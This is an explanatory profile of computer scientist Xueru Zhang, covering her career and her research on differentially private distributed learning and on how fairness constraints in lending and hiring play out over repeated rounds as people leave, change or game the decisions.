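# Xueru Zhang: career and research, from a University of Michigan PhD to the Ohio State faculty

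## Who is Xueru Zhang, and how did she reach the Ohio State faculty?

Xueru Zhang is a computer scientist at The Ohio State University. She works on machine learning, in which a program works out rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and she studies in particular what happens when such programs make decisions about people. For example, a bank might train a model on data from past applicants and use it to decide who gets a loan. Those decisions change what people do before they apply again, so the bank trains its next model on data from a population that the last one helped to shape. Zhang describes this cycle mathematically and works out where it leads. She began with privacy and fairness as a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, and has since applied the same approach to generative models, which produce text and images.

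### From Beihang to Ohio State

Zhang earned a bachelor's degree in electronic and information engineering at Beihang University in Beijing in 2015 and a master's degree at Michigan in 2016. Both dates come from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021), the University of Notre Dame's announcement of an online talk she gave on 16 February 2021 as a doctoral candidate. Later that year she completed her PhD in Electrical and Computer Engineering under Mingyan Liu. The first half of her thesis deals with privacy and the second with the long-term effects of fairness rules, the same two topics she covered in the Notre Dame talk.

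Zhang most likely joined Ohio State in the 2021–22 academic year. The university first appears in the dated news list on her website in April 2022, when it gave her a research award, so she joined between finishing her doctorate and that month.

Her present rank is also slightly uncertain. The latest dated document that gives it, the title slide of a talk from early 2025, lists her as an assistant professor of Computer Science and Engineering. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, October 2026), which lists Zhang as last author, gives her affiliation as Ohio State but no title. She may have been promoted since early 2025, as American universities usually decide on tenure after about six years. She is also affiliated with Ohio State's Translational Data Analytics Institute, where the university lists her under responsible data science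 and the foundations of AI, and also under computational health.

### Honours and research money

Most of her honours date from around the end of her doctorate. In April 2020 she won a Rackham Predoctoral Fellowship, which funds advanced Michigan doctoral students while they finish their dissertations. Graduate programmes across the university nominate candidates each spring, according to Rackham Graduate School's *2025–2026 Predoctoral Fellows*, and the fellowships date back to the 1930s. That autumn, a few months before finishing her degree, she was one of three doctoral students from her department to attend Rising Stars in EECS. The University of Michigan described it as an intensive workshop for outstanding women who want academic careers in electrical engineering and computer science. In June 2021 the California Institute of Technology invited her to speak at its Young Investigator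 Forum. In April 2022 she won an internal Ohio State award, the President's Research Excellence Accelerator Award, her first listed honour as a faculty member.

Zhang began receiving grants soon afterwards. In August 2022 she received a pilot award from Ohio State's Center for Clinical and Translational Science, in September a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for research on fairness in machine learning, and in October support from the networking company Cisco. The data analytics institute gave her a pilot award for interdisciplinary research in March 2023. She also names Nationwide Children's Hospital among her funders, which fits the medical side of her work.

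NSF has become the main public source of Zhang's research funding. Wei and colleagues acknowledge six NSF awards, three of them from the agency's division for information and intelligent systems. The acknowledgement covers all four co-authors, so Zhang may not lead every award. One of the six, number 2202699, is probably the fairness grant of September 2022. The papers NSF lists under it go well beyond fairness. Several concern people who adapt to a model's decisions, others concern privacy, and one presents a dataset for predicting drought across the contiguous United States. If the match is right, a grant that Zhang announced as funding for fairness research has supported much of her research programme.

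### The people she works with

Zhang's doctoral adviser, Mingyan Liu, has been the most constant influence on her published work, co-authoring thirteen of the fifteen papers Zhang listed at the end of her doctorate. Liu chaired Michigan's department of Electrical and Computer Engineering and had become associate dean for academic affairs in the College of Engineering by 2023, according to the department's yearly magazine.

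Mohammad Mahdi Khalili is close behind with twelve. He worked with Zhang and Liu on keeping data private while several computers solve a problem together. They also studied how to price cyberattack insurance so that customers still protect themselves, and what a buyer should pay people for the use of their private data. These economic questions are relevant to Zhang's later models of fairness, which also treat people as agents who respond to how they are treated.

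Two of the fifteen papers applied that idea to fairness. Cem Tekin, an electrical engineer at Bilkent University in Ankara, co-authored the first, a 2019 paper on people who stop using a system that serves them badly. Yang Liu, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, co-authored the second, a 2020 paper on how lending or hiring decisions alter people's qualifications. Liu and Zhang have continued to collaborate, including on a 2026 paper about image generators trained on their own output.

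Yang Liu also led a $1 million NSF project called "Fairness in Machine Learning with Human in the Loop". According to Ohio State University's *Tracing back to bias*, his co-leaders were Mingyan Liu, Ming Yin of Purdue University and Parinaz Naghizadeh, who was then an assistant professor of engineering at Ohio State. Zhang was not one of the project's leaders, but she studied the same subject. Yang Liu told UC Santa Cruz (2021) that research that concentrates on fixed datasets "does not address the dynamic interaction between people and AI". Naghizadeh co-wrote two papers with Zhang in 2022 on how people game, or improve themselves for, an algorithm that evaluates them. At Ohio State, Zhang also works with Ping Zhang, a specialist in AI for medicine, on domain generalization, which means training a model on data from some sources, such as a few hospitals, so that it performs well on data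 from a source not used in training.

Much of her service to the field has been organising events for people with these interests. In July 2020 she organised a session on fairness and bias with Swetasudha Panda and Emily Black at a Women in Machine Learning event. She helped organise the Workshop on Socially Responsible Machine Learning twice, in 2021 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and in 2022 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). At the end of 2023 she took on the discussion of "long-term fairness" at the workshop Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Time. The workshop was part of NeurIPS, the field's largest annual conference, and its theme was close to the question she had been working on since 2019.

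### What she set out to do

Zhang describes her aims most fully in *Research Statement*, an undated five-page document. It cites no work newer than a paper for the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and her website records that paper's acceptance in December 2020. The document therefore dates from the winter of 2020–21, about the time of the Notre Dame talk, and she probably wrote it to apply for faculty jobs.

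Zhang starts from two ways AI systems fail people. Some violate social norms such as privacy, security and fairness, because their makers built them from sensitive data or use them for decisions with serious consequences. A less familiar failure arises because most designers assume that conditions won't change while their system operates, and so ignore how people react to it. The system can then have unintended effects, even if it met every requirement at release.

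Three questions follow. How can a designer build social constraints into an AI system and keep it useful? How do the system and the people around it affect each other over the long term? What interventions would lead individuals to behave in ways that benefit people, the system, or both? The first is a familiar engineering trade-off. The other two require some theory of human behaviour, and Zhang acknowledged a weakness in her field's methods. Most studies of people facing an algorithm borrow from game theory and assume full rationality, an assumption that she wrote "may not hold in practice". She proposed collecting data on real behaviour through online surveys and crowdsourcing platforms and training interpretable models on it.

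She also planned to study strategic behaviour, in which people change their features or effort to get a better decision from a model. The difficulty is rewarding the right kind of change. A lender, for example, wants applicants to become better at repaying loans rather than just learn which answers get them approved. By May 2022, major conferences had accepted two of her papers on the subject.

In the statement, Zhang claims that her research was among the earliest to give a theoretical explanation of how fair AI systems affect social groups over the long term. The dates of her papers make this plausible, but the statement is meant to recommend her.

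### Her public views on AI safety

On AI safety as such, her clearest public statement is a short set of slides. Zhang (2025), in *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem*, divides safety into four parts, which correspond to different points in the cycle between a model and the people around it:

- Safe training means that the model withstands noisy, mistaken or manipulated data.
- Safe deployment means that it still works when conditions differ from those in its training data.
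- Safe perception is her term for alignment with social values.
- Safe downstream effects are the desirable behaviour that a model's decisions ought to bring about in people.

Most of her research belongs under the last heading, and so do her examples. She cites the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, who studied how people in Colombia manipulated the data used to decide who could receive welfare. She also quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo on the mathematical theory of option prices. In their account, the theory succeeded because traders adopted it and so moved the market toward its predictions, not because it had found a pattern that already existed.

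One of Zhang's listed research tasks is to examine the long-term impact of short-term safety assurance. This applies the lesson of her fairness research to safety, since a safeguard that passes its test today may change people's behaviour in a way that makes it ineffective later.

Zhang very probably gave this talk at an NSF workshop on the science of safe AI, which Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025. The slides are on the university's server, and the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists her as a participant. The agenda on the university's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* page includes a session of lightning talks by researchers in NSF's programme on safe learning-enabled systems. Zhang takes no position on catastrophic risk from advanced AI in her slides, and there is no known interview or signed statement in which she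 takes one or endorses a particular policy for governing AI.

### Four ideas that recur in her work

Differential privacy guarantees that the probabilities of a computation's possible outputs change little when one person's data changes. Random noise can provide this guarantee, as in an old survey method where each person secretly tosses a coin before answering an embarrassing yes-or-no question. They answer truthfully if it lands heads; otherwise they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says yes three times in four, while someone whose true answer is no says yes one time in four. A single yes is weak evidence of that person's true answer, but an analyst who knows these odds can estimate the share of true yeses in a large group.

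The privacy loss, written ε (epsilon), bounds how much an output can reveal about one person. In the survey, it reflects the fact that a yes is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. Privacy loss adds up over repeated releases. If the same person answers the question twice, with fresh coins each time, two yeses are nine times as likely from a true yes as from a true no. Adding more noise lowers ε but makes the estimate less accurate. In her doctoral research on privacy, Zhang tried to improve this tradeoff.

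A fairness constraint is a rule that makes some statistic of a model's decisions equal, or nearly equal, across social groups. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second could repay, so the groups' qualification rates are 60% and 30%. Demographic parity requires the lender to accept both groups at the same rate. If it accepts 40 from each, at least ten loans in the second group go to people who cannot repay. Equal opportunity requires the same acceptance rate only among qualified people. Lending to 48 of the 60 and 24 of the 30 satisfies it, because both rates are 80%, although the first group still gets twice as many loans that can be repaid.

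In a feedback loop, a model's decisions or outputs change people or data, which then shape the next model. Zhang gives the example of employers who rely heavily on grades, which gives students a reason to cheat. The next year's grades are a less reliable measure of ability, so any hiring model the employers retrain on them is less reliable too.

Such a loop is in equilibrium when the next round leaves its state unchanged. For example, if one in ten qualified people in a group lose their qualification each year and one in five unqualified people gain it, a group that starts half qualified will be 55 per cent qualified after a year. The share then rises more slowly until it levels off at two thirds, where gains and losses are equal. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good state, and a loop can have several, so the starting point may determine which one it reaches. A fairness constraint changes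 who gets loans from a lender, which changes the yearly gains and losses and can move the equilibrium up or down.

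## What did her doctoral research on privacy achieve?

Most of Zhang's doctoral work on privacy deals with how small leaks of private information accumulate. Suppose five hospitals want to train one model that predicts which patients will need to come back within a month. None of them may share its records, so each fits a model to its own patients, sends the result to the others and adjusts its model after seeing theirs. Every message still depends on the records, so someone who collects the messages can infer things about individual patients, and each round adds more evidence.

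She measures the leaks with the formal version of differential privacy. A randomised algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

The factor of three in the coin-toss survey corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely.

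Tao Zhang and Quanyan Zhu's 2017 method, which was the starting point for Xueru Zhang's, limited the privacy loss of one party in one round. *Improving the Privacy and Accuracy of ADMM-Based Distributed Algorithms* (Zhang, Khalili and Liu, 2018) instead counted every message from every party in every round towards the privacy loss, because an attacker can combine them all. The 2017 method does poorly by this stricter standard.

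### The algorithm she modified

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) lets several parties solve one optimisation problem together without a central computer. Each party i keeps its own model f_i, a list of weights for features such as age or occupation. Every round has three steps:

1. In the local update, each party looks for a model that fits its own data and stays close to its neighbours' models.
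2. In the exchange, it sends the new model to its neighbours.
3. In the correction, it compares the models and adds any disagreement to a running total, which pushes its next update toward agreement.

In symbols, the local update is

f_i(t+1) = the f that minimises O(f, D_i) + 2λ_i(t)·f + η Σ_j ‖f − ½(f_i(t) + f_j(t))‖²

and the correction is

λ_i(t+1) = λ_i(t) + (η/2) Σ_j (f_i(t+1) − f_j(t+1))

Here O(f, D_i), the only term that uses private data, is mainly the model's error on the party's own records, λ_i is the running total of disagreement, and the sums run over the party's neighbours j. The penalty parameter η sets how strongly moving away from the midpoint between a party's last model and each neighbour's is penalized.

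ADMM needs relatively few rounds, so it leaks information fewer times. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k rounds, against 1/√k for simpler methods that follow the slope of the error, so cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as many rounds instead of a hundred times as many. But each party has to solve a whole optimisation problem every round, which makes the effect of added noise harder to analyse.

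### Making the method tolerate more noise

Zhang's first idea was to make ADMM more robust, so that the parties could add more noise without ruining the result. Ordinary ADMM uses the same η for every party and every round, but in her modified version, M-ADMM, each party picks its own η and raises it as training goes on.

A higher η means smaller steps, so without noise the models take longer to reach the best solution. When noise is added, an update can push a model away from that solution, and a smaller step keeps it from moving as far. Zhang and her co-authors also put the noise inside the penalty term, where η multiplies it. Raising η therefore increases the noise while shrinking the steps, which improves privacy with little loss of accuracy.

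Their bound on the total privacy loss makes the effect of η visible. For each party, it is the sum over all rounds of

C(1.4c₁ + α_i(t)) / (η_i(t) V_i B_i)

where V_i is the party's number of neighbours, B_i is its number of records, and α_i(t) is larger when the noise is smaller. C and c₁ are constants of the learning problem. If nothing else changes, doubling η in one round halves that round's contribution. The total for the whole network is that of its worst-protected party, so one small clinic among large hospitals can determine the guarantee for everyone.

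Zhang and colleagues tested M-ADMM on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. After removing incomplete records, they had data on 45,223 people, each described by 105 numbers. They divided the records among five parties, and later among a hundred, and ran each setting ten times. With suitable settings, M-ADMM was both more accurate and more private than the 2017 method. They show the gains as curves, without a table of figures. They measured accuracy on the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models predict for new people.

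They also argued for keeping η secret. An attacker who knows every record but one, all the relevant messages and a party's values of η can infer the missing record with high confidence, but not without η. A small enough total privacy loss would prevent that inference even if the attacker knew η, so secrecy helps most when the formal guarantee is weak.

The larger problem is that M-ADMM's improvement is limited to "suitable settings". Zhang, Khalili and Liu acknowledged in *Recycled ADMM* (2019) that it depends heavily on the choice of penalty parameters and "is not guaranteed".

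### Reusing what the parties have already sent

Her second idea is more dependable. Zhang, Khalili and Liu (2018) modified the algorithm in *Recycled ADMM*, the conference paper that preceded the 2019 article. Their version, R-ADMM, uses private data only in every other round.

Odd rounds work as before, with noise added to the local update. To improve its model further, a party needs the gradient, which describes how the error on its records changes as the weights change. At the solution of an odd round, the terms of the local update sum to zero, so the gradient plus the noise equals a combination of models and corrections that anyone can compute from the messages already sent. In the even round, the party uses this noisy gradient to take one more step without using its records again.

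Under differential privacy, no calculation on an output that is already private can reveal anything more about the data, a property called immunity to post-processing. The even rounds are such calculations, so they add nothing to the total privacy loss. They also take less computation, because a short formula replaces an optimisation problem. The approximation can make the models temporarily worse, but the next odd round compensates for this.

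For example, 20 updates at ε = 0.1 each total 2.0 by simple addition. If only 10 of them use the data, the total is 1.0, and the largest factor by which one record can change an outcome's probability falls from about 7.4 to 2.7. The parties can instead keep the total at 2.0 and allow 0.2 for each of the 10 updates. Each update then needs only half as much noise if the noise is inversely proportional to ε, as in the simplest mechanisms.

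Simple addition assumes the worst case in every round. Tighter accounting methods allow the guarantee to fail with a tiny probability δ so that the total grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of rounds when each loss is small. For 20 updates at 0.1, this makes no useful difference. For 1,000 updates, simple addition gives a total of 100, while zero-concentrated differential privacy, a standard method, gives about 20 at δ = 0.00001. Cutting the updates that touch data to 500 then lowers the total to about 13, a reduction of about a third, compared with half under simple addition. Both of the ideas work under any accounting method, as Zhang and colleagues noted, but the gain from reuse is smaller under the tighter ones.

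The 2019 article combined the two ideas in MR-ADMM, which reuses results in even rounds and lets each party raise its own η. Zhang and her coauthors trained on the records of 40,000 people from the Adult dataset and tested on the other 5,223. They set the noise so that four private methods had about the same bound on total privacy loss. R-ADMM was more accurate than both ordinary private ADMM and M-ADMM, and MR-ADMM was the most accurate. Its lead was largest under the strictest privacy requirement and also appeared in the test error rate. The article again shows the gains in plots, and they come from one dataset.

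The privacy bound and the convergence result both apply only to convex problems, which means roughly that the error has no local minimum worse than the global one. The logistic regression in all three papers meets this condition, but neural networks generally do not. The analysis also shows that the noise grows with the number of features, so more features require more data for the same accuracy. That is manageable with 105 features but would be a serious obstacle for a model with millions of weights.

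Others soon tried to improve on these methods. *Differentially Private ADMM for Convex Distributed Learning* (2020) lists Zhang's work among the few private versions of ADMM and says that balancing privacy and usefulness well is still a challenge. It proposes making several approximate updates in each round, again for convex problems.

### The reuse idea in federated learning

The post-processing argument does not need convexity, and Zhang later applied it to federated learning, in which a central server coordinates many clients, such as phones or hospitals, that train on their own data. *Federated Learning with Reduced Information Leakage and Computation* (Yin, Tan et al., 2024) introduces Upcycled-FL, a strategy that replaces every even-numbered round of training with an approximation built from earlier results and can be added to many existing federated methods. Yin and colleagues found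 that Upcycled-FL consistently improved the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy in experiments on synthetic and real data. Zhang, Tongxin Yin of Michigan and Xuwei Tan of Ohio State are equal first authors of the paper, and Khalili and Mingyan Liu are co-authors.

*Providing Differential Privacy for Federated Learning Over Wireless* (2024), a follow-up, compares Upcycled-FL with two established methods, FedAvg and FedProx, and runs Upcycled-FL for twice as many rounds. All three methods then use the clients' data equally often, so the benefit of reuse here is extra training instead of less leakage.

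Recycling is also useful beyond privacy. *Layer-Wise Update Aggregation with Recycling for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (Kim et al., 2025) reuses old updates for selected layers of a neural network to reduce communication. On AG News, a benchmark for sorting news articles by topic, this method nearly matched FedAvg's accuracy with 17% of the communication.

### Publishing a number every day

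Leaks also add up when one organisation publishes a statistic repeatedly, such as a clinic's daily count of patients. The total privacy loss grows without bound over time if the organisation uses the obvious method, adding fresh noise to each day's figure, and the amount of noise stays limited.

Zhang, Khalili and Liu (2021), in *Differentially Private Real-Time Release of Sequential Data*, again made use of what was already public. Today's count usually resembles yesterday's, so the clinic can estimate it from yesterday's published figure at no further cost to privacy. Publishing only such estimates would let the errors pile up. The clinic therefore mixes the estimate with the true count and adds noise:

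published figure = (1 − w) × estimate + w × true count + noise

If, for example, the estimate is 100, the true count is 110 and w is 0.3, the clinic publishes 103 plus noise. One more patient would raise that figure by 0.3 instead of 1, so the same noise hides the patient better. With suitable weights, the total privacy loss stays below a fixed limit however long the clinic keeps publishing. But those weights must shrink toward zero, so later figures depend less and less on the true count.

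Unlike earlier methods, this one doesn't need the complete sequence or advance knowledge of how the days are related. It learns the relationship from the published figures. It protects a person's whole history, not just one day. The main model assumes that each value depends linearly on the one before and that this pattern is stable over time. The pattern would change at the start of an epidemic, and the estimates would probably lag behind.

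Zhang reports that the method can be used in communication between vehicles. A cruise controller can save fuel and cut emissions if it has data on what nearby vehicles are doing, but constantly broadcasting a car's movements reveals a lot about its driver. She and her co-authors applied the method to this problem in papers published in 2019 and 2020.

More recently, in *Delay-allowed Differentially Private Data Stream Release*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) pointed out that not every stream needs real-time publication and studied how delaying publication can help. In *Adaptive Privacy of Sequential Data Releases Under Collusion*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) considered several recipients who request data at different times and may share what they receive. Zhang's method does not address that case because it produces a single sequence for everyone.

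### Paying people for their data

Zhang, Khalili and Liu also studied how a buyer of data can compensate people for unavoidable privacy loss. A broker collects the sellers' data, runs a differentially private calculation and gives the buyer only the result. The buyer pays each seller according to how much privacy that person lost. Because people value their privacy differently, the broker designs the contract and the algorithm together, giving each seller a suitable level of protection while keeping the buyer's bill as low as possible for the required accuracy. Zhang reports that this gives the buyer considerably better accuracy for the money than other private algorithms. However, the sellers have to trust the broker with their raw data, which the hospitals in the ADMM setting want to avoid.

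### When a private choice is also a fair one

The last of her doctoral privacy papers, *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (Khalili, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), also concerns fairness, the subject of the other half of her thesis. In it, an employer has a fixed number of places and a model that gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. To protect the applicants' data, the employer uses the exponential mechanism, a lottery in which applicants with higher scores have better odds. With one place to fill, an applicant with score r is chosen with probability proportional to exp(εr/2). When ε is 0, every applicant has the same chance. An applicant who scores 0.9 is about 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as one who scores 0.5 when ε is 2, and about 55 times as likely when ε is 20.

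Their fairness standard is equal opportunity, which means that qualified applicants from both groups have the same chance of selection. They proved that some ε above zero achieves this exactly if qualified members of one group have the higher average score, but qualified members of the other are more likely to win when the top score always wins. Both can be true when the second group's scores are much more spread out. The lottery's advantage then shifts from the group with the higher average at low ε to the group with more top scorers at high ε, so at some ε in between, neither group has an advantage.

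This does not contradict a 2019 result by Rachel Cummings and colleagues, who showed that no differentially private classifier can be perfectly fair and also more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer. Cummings and colleagues dealt with choosing a classifier from private data, whereas Khalili and colleagues took the scoring model as given and filled a fixed number of places.

The lottery made the employer less likely to choose a qualified applicant. In one test with real credit scores, the researchers compared Asian applicants with a combined group of white and Hispanic applicants. With one place to fill, the lottery was perfectly fair at ε = 10.35, and the winner was qualified 94% of the time, against 97% when the top score always won. But an ε of 10.35 lets one person's data change an outcome's probability by a factor of about 31,000, which is hardly a privacy guarantee.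 In a simulated example, the lottery was fair at a more meaningful ε of 2.76, but the winner was qualified only 50% of the time, compared with 96% when the top score always won and about 40% in a purely random draw.

Perfect fairness sometimes required a purely random draw. In the same credit-score test, with three or four places to fill, no ε above zero gave qualified Black and white applicants the same chance.

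## How can a fairness rule harm the group it is meant to protect?

The private lottery could make a single round of hiring fair. In the second half of her thesis, Zhang studied how a fairness constraint affects a group over many rounds, as it changes who applies and how qualified they are.

Write D = 1 for acceptance, Y = 1 for a qualified person and S for the person's group, A or B. Demographic parity requires

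Pr(D = 1 | S = A) = Pr(D = 1 | S = B)

and equal opportunity requires

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, S = B)

Both formulas describe a single moment and don't limit how many people in each group will be qualified next year, or how many will still apply. For example, a lender might meet equal opportunity by approving more weak applicants from the group with lower credit scores. Those who default end up with even lower scores, so the group starts the next round in a worse position. Lydia Liu and colleagues modelled a single round in 2018 and found that either constraint could make a group improve, stagnate or decline, according to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field by Gohar, Tang and colleagues. Zhang and her co-authors followed the process over an unlimited number of rounds.

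### When badly served people leave

Some voice assistants make more mistakes with non-native speakers. If those speakers give up on the product, the company has fewer recordings of them, and the next version serves them even worse. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, modelled this cycle with one equation for each group k:

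N_k(t+1) = π_k(t) × N_k(t) + β_k

N_k is the number of users, π_k is the share who stay for another round, and β_k is the number of newcomers, which doesn't change. In the main case, people are more likely to leave if the model makes more errors on their group.

The decision-maker sets a threshold score for each group, accepts everyone above it, and tries to minimize total errors across all users. Without a fairness constraint, it would choose the best threshold for each group, regardless of the group's size. Demographic parity links the thresholds, so raising one means raising the other. The decision-maker must then choose a compromise, which favours the larger group because more of the errors occur there. It makes less accurate decisions for the smaller group, which loses more users and has even less weight in the next compromise. Using one threshold for everybody, which many people would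 consider equal treatment, has the same effect.

For example, suppose each group gains 100 newcomers a round, and 90% of group A and 80% of group B stay. A group's size levels off at β/(1 − π), where β is the number of newcomers per round and π is the share of users who stay, which gives 1,000 users in A and 500 in B. If the compromise then shifts toward A so that 95% of A and 70% of B stay, the sizes become 2,000 and 333. Group B falls from a third of the users to a seventh, even though it attracts as many newcomers as A.

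Zhang and colleagues proved that once a group's share starts to fall, it falls in every later round. The proof covers a single threshold, demographic parity, and a version of equal opportunity that equalises acceptance among unqualified people instead of qualified ones. It assumes that the groups start in proportion to their newcomers, both grow at first, and the distribution of scores within each group stays fixed. The researchers warn that a group may disappear, but with a steady supply of newcomers its share approaches zero only if almost nobody leaves the other group.

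The proposed remedy is to equalise whatever makes people leave. If errors drive people away, the decision-maker should give both groups the same error rate, which keeps each group's long-run share in line with its share of newcomers. This can mean making more errors on the group that is easier to classify, because the other group's error rate can fall only so far. The designer has to know why people leave, because the right constraint is different if they leave because of rejections or for a mixture of reasons. The paper gives a method for finding the constraint in those cases.

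In simulations, every rule except equal error rates left one group dominant in the long run, sometimes even when the other group had more newcomers. The researchers also trained classifiers on the Adult income data, with groups defined by sex, race or nationality. Those data don't record anybody leaving, so the researchers used the model's equation to generate the departures. The experiment therefore tests the mathematics on realistic data, but not whether people behave as the equation assumes.

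### When decisions change who qualifies

A fairness constraint can also affect people who stay. Zhang, Tu and colleagues studied how a lender's or employer's decisions change each group's qualification rate in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020). The lender considers only the current round, and it sees an applicant's score but not whether the applicant is qualified. It gains u₊ from accepting a qualified person and loses u₋ from accepting an unqualified one, so without a constraint it accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least u₋/(u₊ + u₋).

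Let a be the share of qualified people in a group who stay qualified, and b the share of unqualified people who become qualified. If the qualification rate is now q, the next one is

q(t+1) = a × q(t) + b × (1 − q(t))

Setting the two rates equal gives the equilibrium, b/(1 − a + b). With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, group A settles at 0.6. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, group B settles at 0.4, which leaves a gap of 0.2.

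The lender's decisions affect a and b because people respond to acceptance and rejection. Acceptance may give them money, experience or encouragement, which the paper calls the "leg-up" effect. It may also make them complacent, which the paper calls the "lack of motivation" effect. Suppose the lender accepts half of the qualified people and half of the unqualified people in group B, and acceptance helps. Qualified people stay qualified 80% of the time after acceptance and 60% after rejection, so a is 0.7. Unqualified people become qualified 30% of the time after acceptance and 10% after rejection, so b is 0.2. At these acceptance rates, swapping the effects of acceptance and rejection gives the same a and b.

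Now suppose a fairness constraint leads the lender to accept three quarters of both the qualified and the unqualified people in group B, while nothing changes for group A:

| Decisions in group B | a | b | Long-run rate in B | Gap from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half accepted | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Three quarters accepted, acceptance helps | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Three quarters accepted, acceptance discourages | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

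The same change in decisions halves the gap in one case and increases it by half in the other. In practice the lender would probably also accept fewer people from group A, which would strengthen the effect in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this for groups with the same score distributions but different responses to decisions. Both demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the gap if acceptance helps people qualify in the future, and widen it if acceptance discourages them. In either case, the group that was behind stays behind. The proof assumes a single equilibrium, which is guaranteed when decisions have a limited influence on qualification.

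Demographic parity had a larger effect than equal opportunity in all 18 simulated cases, nine where acceptance discouraged people and nine where it helped them. In one case where acceptance discouraged people, the gap between groups was 18 percentage points without a constraint, 21 under equal opportunity and 28 under demographic parity. In one where acceptance helped, the gap was 61 points without a constraint, 49 under equal opportunity and 36 under demographic parity. The benefit was sometimes tiny, and in another case demographic parity reduced the gap only from 18.2 points to 17.7.

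The results change when groups respond alike but have different score distributions, as with an admissions test that is biased against one group. If acceptance helps and some further conditions hold, equal opportunity always narrows the gap in qualification rates, while demographic parity either narrows it or puts the other group behind. In one simulation, a gap of 26 points fell to 17 under equal opportunity and to about 0.2 under demographic parity. If two groups with different score distributions would have reached the same qualification rate without a constraint, imposing either one creates a gap.

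The researchers then started a simulation from American credit-score data, in which 76% of white borrowers and 34% of Black borrowers repaid. They assumed that acceptance helps borrowers. Demographic parity generally produced more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did, and equal opportunity made inequality worse in some settings. In a second simulation, based on records of reoffending, the rates did not always settle, and when the researchers assumed a stronger discouraging effect, they swung back and forth in 29% of the 125 settings tried.

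### What the researchers propose instead

One of their proposals keeps the fairness constraint but changes the thresholds. If acceptance helps people become or stay qualified, more lenient thresholds raise both groups' long-run qualification rates, and if acceptance discourages them from doing so, stricter thresholds raise those rates. The lender loses some immediate profit but may not lose profit over the long run.

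A lender that is legally allowed to violate the fairness constraint for a while can instead choose separate thresholds that lead both groups to the same qualification rate. This works only if there is a rate both groups can reach. In the version of the example where acceptance helps, group B's long-run rate is 0.2 if the lender rejects everyone and 0.6 if it accepts everyone, so no threshold can raise that rate to 0.7.

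The most dependable proposal is to help people directly. Raising any of the four probabilities, such as the chance that a rejected person becomes qualified, always raises the group's long-run qualification rate. Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending in Burkina Faso, where training and good leadership improved repayment. Such support may not close the gap between groups, but a lender can be confident that it helps without knowing the exact probabilities.

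### When people game the decision

*Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) models people who may try to deceive the decision-maker, whereas in the work described so far they responded to past decisions without deception. The decision-maker announces its thresholds, and unqualified people then decide whether to pay to imitate qualified ones, for instance by hiring somebody to take an exam for them. Cheating changes their scores but not their qualifications.

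The benefit of cheating is the difference between a qualified and an unqualified person's chance of passing. If the pass mark is so low that 99% of qualified and 85% of unqualified people pass, cheating adds 14 percentage points to an unqualified person's chance. At a moderate pass mark, with pass rates of 90% and 30%, it adds 60. At a very high one, with rates of 20% and 1%, it adds 19. Cheating is therefore most common when the pass mark is moderate. A fairness constraint that lowers the pass mark encourages cheating if the mark was very high and discourages it if the mark was moderate.

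The constraint usually raises one group's threshold and lowers the other's, but its effect on cheating also depends on where each threshold started. Zhang and colleagues found conditions under which it encourages cheating in one group and discourages it in the other, and conditions under which it discourages cheating in both. It can also encourage cheating in both groups, as demographic parity did for Black and Hispanic borrowers in their credit score simulations when cheating was very costly.

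A decision-maker that expects cheating can cause unfairness even without a fairness constraint. It moves its thresholds away from the middle, accepting more people from groups that would be profitable to accept in full and fewer from groups that would not. In the simulations, the gap between qualified white and Black borrowers' chances of acceptance rose from 14 to 36 percentage points when the lender took cheating into account, and to 56 points when cheating cost Black borrowers less. The researchers had no data on the cost of cheating, so they assumed its distribution.

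Later papers report similar problems. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) shows that a fairness constraint can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve and strengthen the advantaged group's. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) restates a result by Andrew Estornell and colleagues, in which, after people manipulate their data, a classifier trained to be fair has a larger gap between groups than one trained without a fairness constraint. But *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024), which Zhang co-wrote, gives conditions under which adjusting the decision-maker's objective reduces manipulation and promotes fairness.

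Retraining can also limit how much a fairness rule helps. Checking whether each applicant is truly qualified is expensive, so organisations sometimes let a model label new data and then train the next model on those labels. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024), Tian Xie and Zhang studied this practice when applicants also adapt to each model. They found that applicants become more and more likely to be accepted, while the share who are truly qualified may fall. Imposing a fairness constraint in every round may not help the disadvantaged group in the long run. They proposed a refined retraining process to stabilise the system. Zhang later studied a related feedback loop in generative models.

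### Do people respond as the models assume?

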